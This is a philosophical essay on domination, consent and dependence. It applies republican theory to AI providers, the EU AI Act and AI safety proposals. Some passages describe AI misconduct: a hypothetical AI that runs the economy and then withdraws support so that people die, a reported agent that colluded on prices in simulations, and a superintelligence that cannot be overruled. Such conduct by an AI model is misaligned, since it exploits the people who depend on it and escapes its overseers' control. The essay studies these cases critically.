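| Return to users | Within days, if they paid | None in ChatGPT | After 19 days |

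A provider can't have a duty to supply what the law forbids it to supply. On Goodin's principle, the duty to protect foreign customers from an abrupt loss would fall on the government, because those customers were now vulnerable to its choices and it could have given them more time. The government might have had security reasons that outweighed this duty, although Anthropic disputed them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions, so the government kept this power after the order ended.

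Anthropic still had other duties. It told customers what had happened, kept its other models running and worked to restore access. American customers lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Perhaps it could have prepared a way to distinguish them, but that might have meant collecting identity documents from everyone.

*The Vendor Who Disappears*, a commentary on the case, says that thousands of products suddenly lost the models they ran on. Most customers had presumably been using something else the week before, since the models were only three days old. But the commentary's advice to keep a tested substitute, ideally from another country, is sensible for anyone who has relied on a model for years. Providers have good reason to make switching easy before anything goes wrong, because it protects their customers even when they aren't free to serve them.

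### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The law rarely requires any of this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few requirements to plan for continuity or to help users when a companion service closes. The EU's AI Act does restrict how AI may exploit vulnerable people. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) has four elements, and all of them must be present:

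1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The clinic falls outside the ban because the second element protects only human beings. Suppose instead that Ines's provider raises her price from 20 a month to 60. If its managers set the price themselves, an AI system probably didn't exploit anything. Pricing software that detected her dependence might meet the first element, but dependence on a service isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind courts, include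 extreme poverty, temporary unemployment and heavy debt among the relevant situations, but exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. A separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover the exploitation of loneliness.

The third element is also doubtful. The guidelines require a substantial effect on Ines's behaviour, though not proof that the system impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She knows the price and goes on buying a service she already wanted. The fourth element is significant harm, and an extra 40 a month probably doesn't meet it for someone with a job. Under the guidelines, common, legitimate commercial practices also aren't harmful exploitation in themselves.

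A stronger case would involve an AI system that finds people deep in debt and charges them more for insurance. According to the guidelines, charging poorer customers higher insurance prices could cause serious harm, because it may leave them unable to cope with a sudden loss. A regulator would still have to show that the system distorted customers' behaviour, for example by pushing them into cover they couldn't afford. If it did, their agreement to the price would be no defence. According to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act, consent can't make a banned practice lawful.

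## Domination without coercion

Under most theories of coercion and exploitation, the landlady neither coerces nor exploits the lodger, because she has made no threat and charges the ordinary rent. But some political philosophers, called republicans after the ancient Roman republic, think the lodger is still not fully free, because she can stay only as long as the landlady lets her.

### The kind master

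Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes for years is still unfree, because he can do so only while his master stays willing. Isaiah Berlin had compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit replies that a doorkeeper who can shut the doors at his own discretion is in charge even if he never shuts one.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave three conditions for domination. A dominates B if A has:

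1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain choices that B is in a position to make.

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) says that A interferes with B by removing one of B's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A usually replaces an option by attaching a penalty to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit first used "arbitrary" for power that didn't have to follow the interests B would acknowledge, and now prefers to speak of power that B doesn't control. In either sense, power can be arbitrary without being unreasonable. The third condition leaves out choices that B couldn't make anyway. If a man can't walk, nobody can dominate him in the choice of whether to walk to work, though his disability may put him in other people's power in other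 ways.

In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could dismiss a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time he lets her say what she likes. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty. He doesn't think every such power is serious, but it becomes so when it extends to the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs, and leaves people unable to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The lodger fails this test if she has good reason to defer to her landlady, for example by laughing at her jokes.

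### Dependence, imbalance and arbitrariness

Frank Lovett (not the Lovett who argued that coercion subordinates its victims) set out a related theory in 2010. On his account, domination grows with how hard it would be for the weaker party to leave, how unequal the two sides' power is, and how arbitrary the stronger party's power is. The first two increased a great deal for the clinic over three years, even before the provider raised its price.

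| | At first | Three years later, before the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: what the clinic would lose each year by leaving | 30 | 230 |
| Imbalance: the share of its gain from having the work done that the clinic would lose | 9% | 70% |
| Imbalance: what the provider would lose | One customer among several hundred | One customer among several hundred |
| Arbitrariness: what limits the price once the contract ends | Nothing but the clinic's alternative | Nothing but the clinic's alternative |

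The provider had no more discretion in the third year than in the first, but its discretion came to matter because the clinic could no longer leave easily.

Dependence is better measured by what the clinic would lose by leaving if it were still paying 70, the price it accepted when it was free to refuse. If we use the price after the rise instead, the provider seems to make the clinic less dependent by charging it more, since the clinic would lose 130 by leaving at 170 but only 1 at 299. There is some truth in this, because a provider that charges 299 can't demand anything further. But it has so little power left only because it has already used the rest to raise the price.

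Frank Lovett has since dropped the requirement that domination involve unequal power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the change to an example from Andreas Schmidt, in which two equally good gunslingers meet where there is no law. Each could kill the other at will, so each seems to dominate the other. Similarly, if the provider's customers joined together and became as hard to replace as the provider, the two sides might dominate each other.

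He also disagreed with Pettit about arbitrariness. In his 2010 book, power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone knows, even if the people under it have no say in those rules. He accepted that apartheid might cease to be domination if officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be unjust. If the provider bound itself to a published formula that charged each customer halfway between the cost of supply and the customer's cost of doing without, the clinic could predict its bill exactly but would still pay 170. Pettit can call this power arbitrary because the clinic has no control over it. Pettit's test seems better here, since unpredictable prices were never the clinic's main trouble.

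### Whether an offer can interfere

Pettit's first condition is hard to apply to someone who only makes offers, or declines to make them. In a footnote, Pettit says a reward doesn't take away an option if the person can reject it. Suppose a firm offers a councillor money to vote for its car park. She can still vote for the car park and refuse the money, so the firm has only added an option. If she couldn't refuse the money, she could no longer vote for the car park unpaid. Pettit thinks this would reduce her freedom just as a penalty would.

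By this reasoning, the provider doesn't interfere when it offers another year at 170, because the clinic can still do the work itself for 300. But the clinic could answer that it used to have the service for 70, and that the provider has replaced this option with a more expensive one. Whether the provider has replaced it depends on whether the clinic still had that option once the contract ended, which is the old problem of baselines. Niko Kolodny, Pettit's main recent critic, thinks that to interfere with someone is to invade their body or property, or to leave them with worse choices than they are entitled to. Pettit says that his own view is not very different. If so, we can't tell whether the provider interfered without knowing what the clinic was entitled to, and Pettit's definition of interference is less free of moral judgment than he wants.

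A refusal to deal is easier to count as interference when it penalises some other choice. The employer in Pettit's example would only stop buying the worker's labour, yet Pettit treats his power to do so as a power over what she says. The provider could likewise refuse to renew because the clinic had criticised it in public, and the clinic would then lose its record keeping. The provider has this power whenever it may refuse to renew for any reason it likes, and we can see that without knowing whether 170 is a fair price.

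Tom O'Shea goes further, arguing that a sick person can be in others' arbitrary power when they merely fail to help her, for instance if nobody will drive her to a clinic she can't reach alone. This account fits dependent people well. But nearly everyone could withhold help from somebody, so O'Shea needs another test, such as how badly the person needs the help and how few others could give it.

### Markets and the freedom to leave

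Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett both treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination. On this view, the objection to a kind master does not extend to such markets, even though sellers change their prices and employers dismiss staff without asking anyone's permission. No single seller sets the price, and a worker can leave an employer who tries to exploit her. Pettit thinks market power becomes a threat mainly where monopolies exist or the law protects workers and consumers too weakly.

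Paul Sagar finds this too relaxed. In *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019), he complains that Pettit says almost nothing about markets in his major books, although markets are a major problem for his theory. If the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, they aren't free just because most employers and landlords behave well.

Pettit's best reply is that easy exit removes the power to abuse, rather than only making abuse unlikely. If the clinic could move overnight to an equally good provider, its present one could ask for 170 but couldn't get it. Robert Taylor has built a political programme on this idea. He would break up monopolies and give everyone a grant of capital. Despite Pettit's example of the employer, he would also let employers dismiss workers at will, because dismissal is a weak threat to someone who can easily get an equally good job.

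The reply works only where people can leave easily. Changing jobs may mean moving a family, and the clinic would need years to rebuild the knowledge its staff had lost. Frank Lovett has a fallback for such cases. According to his *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, the 2022 book suggests that the other benefits of markets could outweigh any domination built into them. This position is sensible, but anyone who takes it can no longer say that market freedom and republican freedom are the same.

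### Many masters

G. A. Cohen observed that a worker may be free to leave any employer but not all of them. Alex Gourevitch, who revived the ideas of nineteenth-century American labour reformers, says that such a worker has "many masters". Under Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, the distribution of property doesn't dominate her, because nobody intended it. Gourevitch answers that owners do intend to defend the laws that maintain that distribution, and that these laws leave her no reasonable alternative to working for an owner.

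Bryan thinks the problem is wider than being forced to take a job. If a basic income lets a worker turn down every employer and she starts a business selling phone apps, Apple and Google still decide which apps their stores will carry and on what terms. In 2017, 238 American cities competed to host Amazon's second headquarters. Amazon didn't need to threaten any of them; together they offered billions of dollars in tax breaks and public spending, an exclusive airport lounge, and new street names.

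Bryan therefore asks how far someone relies on other people's cooperation to meet her needs by working, and how far she can make them consider her interests when they decide whether to cooperate and on what terms. Reliance alone is harmless, but it becomes domination when she can't make them do this. Rules against abuse may not give her that power, because they usually leave a platform free to change its fees. Bryan would redistribute economic power or put important platforms under democratic control.

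This test may catch too much. A novelist relies on readers who can stop reading her on a whim, but it would be strange to say that they dominate her. Bryan can reply that dependence comes in degrees, and that hers is slight if she could meet her basic needs some other way. But if she can meet them only by writing, he seems committed to saying that her readers dominate her.

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis, who elsewhere defines exploitation as a form of domination, explains more clearly what makes domination structural. In his example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If a man could as easily have fallen in and would have been treated the same way, the domination is only between the two of them. It becomes structural if someone else pushes only women into pits. Vrousalis calls this third party a regulator, and he counts norms and social roles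 as regulators too. In capitalist economies the chief regulator is the state, which enforces property rights. He thinks that even a worker who enjoys her job and has a decent boss is dominated, because she can do that work only with an owner's permission.

The owners don't have to plan this together. Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, in which prisoners occasionally become guards through a loophole. Each guard has an interest in letting few others through. The share of guards stays at about one in a hundred for as long as the prison lasts, though nobody designed it that way.

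Pettit accepts that poverty, sexist norms and weak bargaining positions make domination easy, but holds that only agents dominate. He and Bryan differ over the five providers that all charge 170. If the clinic can switch freely between them and they aren't acting together, Pettit can say that none of them dominates it, while Bryan can say that the clinic still depends on firms whose terms it cannot influence. Bryan describes the clinic's position better, but his description makes it harder to say who should do something about it. Pettit answers that people can complain to the state, which can change the rules, even when nobody is to blame.

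### Agreeing to be dominated

A man sells himself to a neighbour for life to pay for his daughter's operation. He understands the terms, nobody threatens him, and the neighbour turns out to be kind. On Pettit's definition, the neighbour dominates him from the day the sale takes effect, because domination depends on what the neighbour can now do to him, not on how the neighbour gained that power. The man's consent might show that the neighbour didn't wrong him by accepting the sale, but it doesn't remove the neighbour's power over him.

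An employee who signs freely may then have a manager who decides her shifts, her tasks and whether she keeps her job. Unlike the slave, she can resign. If she would lose little by resigning, she can withdraw her consent whenever the manager goes too far, and he has to bear that in mind. She is protected by still being able to withdraw, not by having once signed. She loses that protection as leaving gets harder, although the contract she agreed to hasn't changed. The clinic lost its protection in the same way between its first contract and its second.

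Consent prevents domination if the person who gives it keeps control of the power she grants. A gambler gives his sister his bank card and tells her to keep it from him, but she must return it within a day if he asks. Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces someone's freedom only if it isn't subject to his will, so the sister doesn't dominate her brother. She would dominate him if she could keep the card for as long as she liked.

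People who badly need money are the most likely to sign away such control. Pettit wants welfare laws partly to prevent anyone from using another person's lack of resources to extract a contract that is likely to leave that person dominated. His argument, like Walzer's case for blocking desperate exchanges, doesn't require showing that anyone's consent was invalid.

### Mere possibility and probability

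Critics object that almost anybody could interfere with anybody else. Matthew Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours. Keith Dowding adds that, whoever you are, some group could stop you from doing what you want if its members joined forces. If all of this is domination, nobody can escape it, and there is little reason to complain about it.

Republicans can reply that domination depends on what people could do to others without much risk to themselves. The giant would go to prison if he attacked anyone. For groups, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor facing a class with a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students could drive the professor out if they all tried, but none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners, however, can count on one another and on the staff to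 get rid of the homeless man.

Pettit makes the same point by distinguishing between an existing agent who can interfere and the mere possibility of such an agent. Only an existing agent can dominate anyone, and he adds that the agent must know about the power. For example, a landlady who wrongly believes she has to give a year's notice doesn't dominate her lodger until she learns otherwise.

A harder objection is that people should care about how likely interference is, not whether someone could interfere. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat up only black children. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children as much as the black children. Pettit agrees that people have more to worry about as interference becomes more likely, but he thinks being in someone's power is a separate ground for complaint.

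The lodger's case suggests that the two views disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the chance that she gets notice this year is 1%, but only because she never complains about the heating, and that complaining would raise it to 30%. The 1% figure doesn't reflect what she gives up to keep the risk low. Someone who cares about probability can account for this by asking how likely notice would be after each thing she might do. The two views then disagree only about a landlady so devoted that nothing the lodger did would make her give notice. Pettit would say that this landlady still dominates the lodger, unless her reluctance made her unable to give notice, as a deep neurosis would. It is hard to believe that she dominates the lodger if her devotion is certain. In practice the lodger can't be certain of it, so she has a good reason, based on probability, to want a longer notice period.

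### Power or inferiority

Kolodny thinks republicans misidentify the slave's complaint. In a 2023 book, he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath anyone in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes the view, someone may be inferior because she is in another's power, because she has less power than others over third parties, or because people regard her less highly for no good reason. Such a relation is objectionable only if nothing tempers it. It is less bad if it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the two are equals in some deeper way. The view resembles the egalitarian account of coercion, on which a mugger wrongs his victim by making her his subordinate.

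Kolodny also argues that republicans can't offer an escape from domination. Republicans want citizens to control the state so that it can't dominate anyone, but then the citizens together could dominate each individual, for example by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that a group can be organised to do one thing without being able to do another. Drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. In the same way, voters can remove a government without being able to single out one citizen for persecution. Pettit's answer is convincing for elections, but less so for a referendum in which a majority could vote away a minority's rights.

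Pettit's main criticism is that inferiority, as Kolodny defines it, depends too much on attitudes. It requires that the stronger person use or welcome the power, or that the weaker one submit to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, by this definition, Nora would no longer be Torvald's subordinate if he were entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regretted his power, although the law would be the same. She could also end her subordination by defying him, so she might be to blame if she didn't, whereas republicans would end it by changing the law.

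Kolodny can reply to the first point that being grateful to someone for not using his power is a form of submission, and the wife of a kind Torvald would probably feel grateful. The two views differ about her only if she feels neither gratitude nor fear. Pettit seems right that she would still have reason to want the law changed, but Kolodny could also support changing it, to protect wives who do feel grateful or afraid. Pettit, who doesn't claim to have refuted Kolodny, concludes that slavery and caste are wrong for several reasons, and that the two theories have drawn different ideals from them.

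The theories also differ over organisations. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. If a company bought the lodger's house and kept the same terms, Kolodny would have to identify the people in the company to whom she was inferior, much as he says that the state, without its "robes and badges", is just other people. Pettit can say that the company dominates her, which seems simpler and more accurate, since the sale hasn't made her home any more secure. The clinic is itself an organisation, and Pettit assumes that domination of it would matter only because of the effect on individuals. The provider's power over the clinic would then matter because of what the provider could do to the clinic's staff and patients.

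## Whether an AI that always asks for consent can still dominate

The clinic's provider never broke the formal consent rule, yet within three years it could charge the clinic far more than before. Some researchers hope that rules roughly like this one could make much more powerful AI systems safe. If people came to depend on such a system for food, electricity and medicine, it might have the same power over them that the provider has over the clinic.

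### Safety through boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "boundary" to mean the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or an abstract space such as cyberspace. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) lists his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. An arbitrary constraint or social norm isn't a boundary in his sense.

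In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines boundaries more exactly as approximate, directed Markov blankets. A Markov blanket separates a system's inside from its outside, so that anyone who knew the blanket's full state would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. Critch's blankets are directed because some parts carry influence inwards, as eyes do, and others carry it outwards, as hands do. They are approximate because no skin or fence keeps everything out. Boundaries appeal to safety researchers partly because they may be easier to identify than preferences, so an AI could learn not to cut others open even without knowing what they valued.

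The researcher davidad made boundaries part of a safety plan in a 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He hoped that people could draw up an intelligible list of features of possible futures, and that keeping them all near zero would very probably ensure existential safety (roughly, that AI doesn't wipe out humanity). He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis and expected much of the list to be boundary violations. According to one explanation quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, such an AI probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer, which happens inside their boundaries, but could stop them dying of violence or pandemics. By 2024 davidad regarded the draft as largely outdated and had moved on to a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

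A ban on every boundary crossing would also ban surgery. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour, an operation that an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent. Critch proposes "boundary protocols", which would let people open their boundaries by agreement, though davidad says he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. The formal consent rule is about the simplest protocol of this kind.

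These proposals are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe. *Safety First* argues that safety only requires avoiding actively harmful outcomes, and that people can work out the rest later. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* likewise presents boundaries as a minimal morality for the first AI systems. davidad also wants to forbid AI to disrespect people's autonomy, but he agrees that boundaries won't be enough even for safety, and that engineers would have to add requirements such as clean air and water. The plan therefore can't be faulted for not making people free, but whether they would be free still matters, because they might live under such an AI for a long time.

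### The AI that runs the economy and stops

One commenter on the compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run things themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. People die as a result, but the AI has respected everyone's boundaries because it never physically attacked anyone.

Someone replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking that promise would be theft. On this view, a promise gives the other person something she builds her plans on, so going back on it is itself a violation of her boundary.

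That works if the AI broke a promise, but not if it agreed to supply people for a year at a time and then declined to renew. Such an AI wouldn't be taking back anything it had given, just as the provider could have left the clinic when the first contract ended. On Goodin's view it might still have a duty to continue, but that duty would come from people's vulnerability, not from any boundary or promise. davidad's extra requirements would help more, because an AI that had to provide clean water couldn't let everyone die of thirst, though it could still demand whatever it liked in return for electricity.

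The commenter's AI is also plainly malicious, and its designers would presumably try hard to prevent malice. The worry about domination applies even if the AI isn't malicious and never stops asking for consent.

### The argument in steps

The argument that an AI could dominate people while always asking for their consent runs:

1. The AI never affects what belongs to a person without that person's valid consent.
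2. It may decide for itself what to ask in return for its services, whom to serve, and whether to continue when an agreement ends.
3. People can't do without those services, or get them elsewhere, at a cost they could bear.
4. Anyone with that much discretion over something people can't bear to lose dominates them.
5. So an AI can always ask for consent and still dominate people.

Wertheimer's point about desperate patients also applies to people who are in no position to refuse the AI. If their agreement didn't count as consent, the consent rule would require the AI to leave them without help. This counts against the objection that the AI does break the rule because these people don't truly consent.

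Another way is to draw a person's boundary more widely, so that it includes the services she relies on. Withdrawing those services would then cross her boundary, but so would closing a village shop she relies on. The boundary would also depend on what people owe one another, so an AI couldn't find it just by studying which parts of the world are causally separate, and the proposals would lose much of their appeal.

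The premise that the AI has discretion depends on how people design it and what laws apply to it. The consent rule doesn't limit that discretion, because refusing to serve someone doesn't intrude on her body or property. Nozick's theory likewise leaves the medical researcher in his example free to refuse.

How easily people can leave is a question of fact. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. They argue that it does not coerce people who can easily buy the meat themselves or use a different assistant, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food does not coerce anyone. The assistant might coerce people if it had become the standard way to shop.

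Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that people already can't escape the algorithms behind advertising and social media. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean disconnecting from the internet almost entirely, even for work. And someone who deletes her social media accounts still lives under politicians whom other users helped to elect. The point about work supports the premise, because it shows how much people would lose by leaving. The point about elections shows instead that an algorithm can affect a person's life through other people's votes, even if she has never needed it for anything.

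The most disputed premise is that this kind of discretion amounts to domination. The premise fits Frank Lovett's theory more easily than Pettit's. Lovett holds that domination grows with dependence and arbitrary power, while Pettit requires a capacity to interfere. But if the AI may refuse service for any reason, it can refuse a town for voting to regulate it, and Pettit counts such a penalty as interference. A defender of the AI could limit its discretion to prices and forbid it to punish anyone. That would weaken the argument that the AI dominates, but someone would have to check its reasons for each refusal, and the consent rule doesn't provide for that.

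### A firm's decisions and the AI's own

The argument assumes that the AI itself decides on the terms. If the provider's managers write a pricing rule and software applies it to the clinic, the managers have the discretion. Steingrüber and Baum similarly say that when an AI's built-in values coerce its users, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose those values, and the AI is only the means.

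Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies the idea of domination to AI systems in fields such as healthcare. Maas argues that their developers and deployers hold uncontrolled power over the people who use the systems or live with the results. Developers and deployers make the important decisions, the systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account, and wider social structures make it hard for users to object.

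According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Government by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it leaves less to officials' judgment. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm might pass on the will of its creators, so customers need to be able to challenge its decisions.

They seem right about a fixed formula. An AI agent that works out its own strategy, as Claude Fable 5 did with the competitor it supplied, is harder to classify. The competitor's terms depended on what the agent chose, though philosophers may doubt that it has a will. If managers watch such an agent closely and can overrule it, they keep the power. If they look only at the profits, the agent makes the choices, although the firm could still take back control. An agent would dominate people by itself only if nobody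 could overrule it.

### Testing each interaction

A stricter test than consent might detect growing dependence. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds on Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities and proposes two conditions that any interaction between an AI system and a person must meet to be permissible.

The model starts with Q, the set of lives a person could lead given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. The function v gives each life a separate score for each goal that matters to her. M(Q, v) contains her best available lives, those that no other life in Q beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Q′ is the set of lives open to her after the interaction.

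Their first condition is that if she could live above a basic minimum before the interaction, covering such things as health and bodily integrity, she must still be able to afterwards. Their second is:

for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ⪰ v(b)

For each of the best lives she could have led before, she must still be able to lead one at least as good by her own standards.

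London and Heidari's model is about humans, but the clinic's figures show how the second condition works over time. Suppose the clinic cares only about how much of the service's value of 400 it keeps each year after paying for the work.

| Step | Best result before | Best result after | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic signs at 70 | 300 | 330 | Yes |
| Its staff leave while the contract runs | 330 | 330 | Yes |
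| The contract ends | 330 | 100 | Not an act by the provider |
| The provider offers to renew at 170 | 100 | 230 | Yes |
| Whole sequence | 300 | 230 | No |

Each of the provider's actions meets the condition, but the sequence as a whole fails it. The loss of the staff makes no difference while the contract runs, because the condition compares only the best results, and the clinic gets its best result by using the service. The loss first matters when the contract ends, and nobody acts at that point. Counting the end of a contract as an interaction would make almost every useful fixed-term contract fail the condition on its last day.

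London and Heidari acknowledge that their model covers only the time of the interaction, and that the choice of time span is an ethical matter. A longer span helps, but someone has to decide how long it should be, and that decision can change the result. The clinic comes out 20 ahead of where its own staff would have left it over four years, but 50 behind over five.

The test works better if the clinic also values being able to manage alone. Keeping its own staff costs more but gives it more independence, so doing so is then one of its best options. When the staff leave, the clinic loses that option and nothing replaces it. But this protects only people who still value independence. Ines used to, but now calls it overrated. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, so the verdict on her adviser depends on whether we use the values she had when she began or the ones she has now.

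They recognise that relying on an AI system for something essential leaves a person vulnerable to its faults, and that firms controlling an essential gateway could demand personal data by threatening to lock people out. But they describe domination as getting someone to do what the dominator wants, regardless of that person's own goals, and they aren't trying to detect power that nobody has used yet.

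### What would have happened if the AI had done nothing

Researchers studying AI side effects had already faced the problem of choosing a baseline. They wanted an AI to complete its task without breaking things nobody had thought to mention, so they penalised it for changing its surroundings. To measure the change, they had to decide what to compare those surroundings with.

An obvious baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never acted. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed how this baseline can go wrong. In their example, an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it smashes at the end. The AI can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have if the AI had done nothing.

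Alexander Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the AI gains nothing by putting it back in danger. But later work noted that if the AI leaves a door open on its way out and the wind is about to blow a vase over, the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close the door, because the open door is now part of the baseline.

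The clinic's missing staff are like the open door. When the contract comes up for renewal, doing nothing means leaving the clinic to manage at a cost of 300, so almost any offer looks harmless by comparison. If the baseline is instead a world where the AI never acted, the clinic would still have its staff, so the AI would have reason to train replacements before it left. But that baseline could also give the AI reason to undo the good it had done, as with the vase on the belt. Someone would still have to decide which effects the AI should reverse, a judgment these penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

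Turner's penalty also measured how much the AI's actions changed its own ability to pursue various goals. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues instead trained AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment, roughly her ability to affect her surroundings. That is much closer to what the clinic needs, but an assistant that does whatever its user asks makes her very powerful, though only while it keeps obeying. A measure of her empowerment would therefore have to leave out what she can do only with the AI's help.

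We could test for domination by measuring what people are sure of getting even if the AI does the worst its rules allow. Game theorists call this a security level. Before the clinic signed, it could be sure of 300 a year, because it could keep its own staff whatever the provider did. When the first contract ended, it could be sure of only 100. This level is the same whether the provider then asks for 170 or goes on charging 70 for decades, so the test detects power that nobody has used. It would also raise concerns about many ordinary services, such as electricity. But if a power company has to supply everyone at a regulated price, its customers' security level stays high even though they could hardly live without electricity.

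### Whether a friendly master is still a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it cared about them. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. A pet with a kind owner is in the same position as Pettit's slave with a kind master, so Sparrow concludes that benevolence doesn't make people free.

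He considers an AI that asks people what they want before it acts. He thinks a government can hold power over free citizens because they can contest its decisions and in the end overthrow it. People could contest a superintelligence's decisions only while it chose to listen, since writers on the subject generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. It also would not be enough for the AI never to want to harm people, if it could harm them whenever it chose to.

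Sparrow thinks people would remain free only if the AI couldn't act against their interests, presumably because its designers had made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, or that it would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake its designers had made about people's interests. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

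His argument applies to the formal consent rule whether or not the AI is able to break it. If the AI keeps the rule only by choice, it could stop, so people would be in its power even if it always asked for their consent. If engineers somehow made the rule unbreakable, people wouldn't need to fear that the AI would attack them. But it could still refuse to serve them, so anyone who depended on it would have reason to stay on good terms with it.

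In *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), Morgan Luck replies that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Luck sets out Sparrow's argument as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us.
3. If we shouldn't want anything to dominate us, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
4. So we shouldn't want such an AI to exist.

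Luck then puts God in place of the AI. Nobody could overthrow an all-powerful God, and even a perfectly good God would have the power to interfere with us without our control. If Sparrow's argument works, it seems we should also want God not to exist. People who hope that God exists must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means completely free.

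In support, Luck describes two futures in which new technology makes people so decadent that they decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In one, a friendly AI can't act against their interests, and they go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can stop them, and does. The second future is better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something could still interfere when that was right. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the intimacy and care they need.

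The alien case shows that it can be good for an AI to be able to stop an atrocity, even one that all of humanity wants to commit. But it doesn't show that the AI should also be free to set the price of electricity. The comparison with parents is an even weaker defence of permanent power, because children grow up. Luck doesn't rely on treating adults as children, and isn't particularly confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of master.

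Luck also doesn't deny that the AI would dominate people, but does deny that this must be bad. The step-by-step argument therefore still stands, though its conclusion may be less alarming in some cases. For example, an AI that followed the consent rule couldn't seize weapons from people planning a massacre, but it could refuse to make weapons for them. If it were forced to serve everyone, it couldn't refuse either.

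### Rival suppliers and human skill

One group of remedies makes it easier for people to leave. Steingrüber and Baum suggest ensuring that people can always choose between several AIs with different values. Suppose a rival would serve the clinic for 70, and moving the records would cost the equivalent of 20 a year. The provider then couldn't charge more than 90 or punish the clinic for criticising it, because the clinic would move.

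However, the rivals have to be independent. If five firms build their services on the same model, a fault or a refusal in that model would affect all of them. And AI agents that set their own prices may collude, as Claude Fable 5 often did in Andon Labs' simulations.

Preserving human skill would help even if every AI supplier refused at once. If keeping two people trained lowered the price the clinic pays from 170 to 120 a year, it would be worth spending up to 50 a year on their training for that reason alone. They would also need practice, perhaps by doing the records by hand for a week each year.

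But a single clinic can't make the local college keep teaching the subject, and a firm that pays for spare human skill may lose business to one that doesn't. This competitive pressure is what drives gradual disempowerment, so preserving skills across a whole economy would probably take public money. Governments already pay for other emergency reserves, such as oil.

### Limits on what the AI may decide

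Other remedies leave people dependent but reduce the AI's discretion. For example, the commenter's AI could be required to give notice before withdrawing, with enough time for people to replace the service. A year might be enough for a clinic, but people who had forgotten how to run an economy might need a generation. The price would also have to stay fixed during the notice period. Otherwise the provider could raise it to force the clinic to give up the service, or collect the higher price while the clinic trained new staff.

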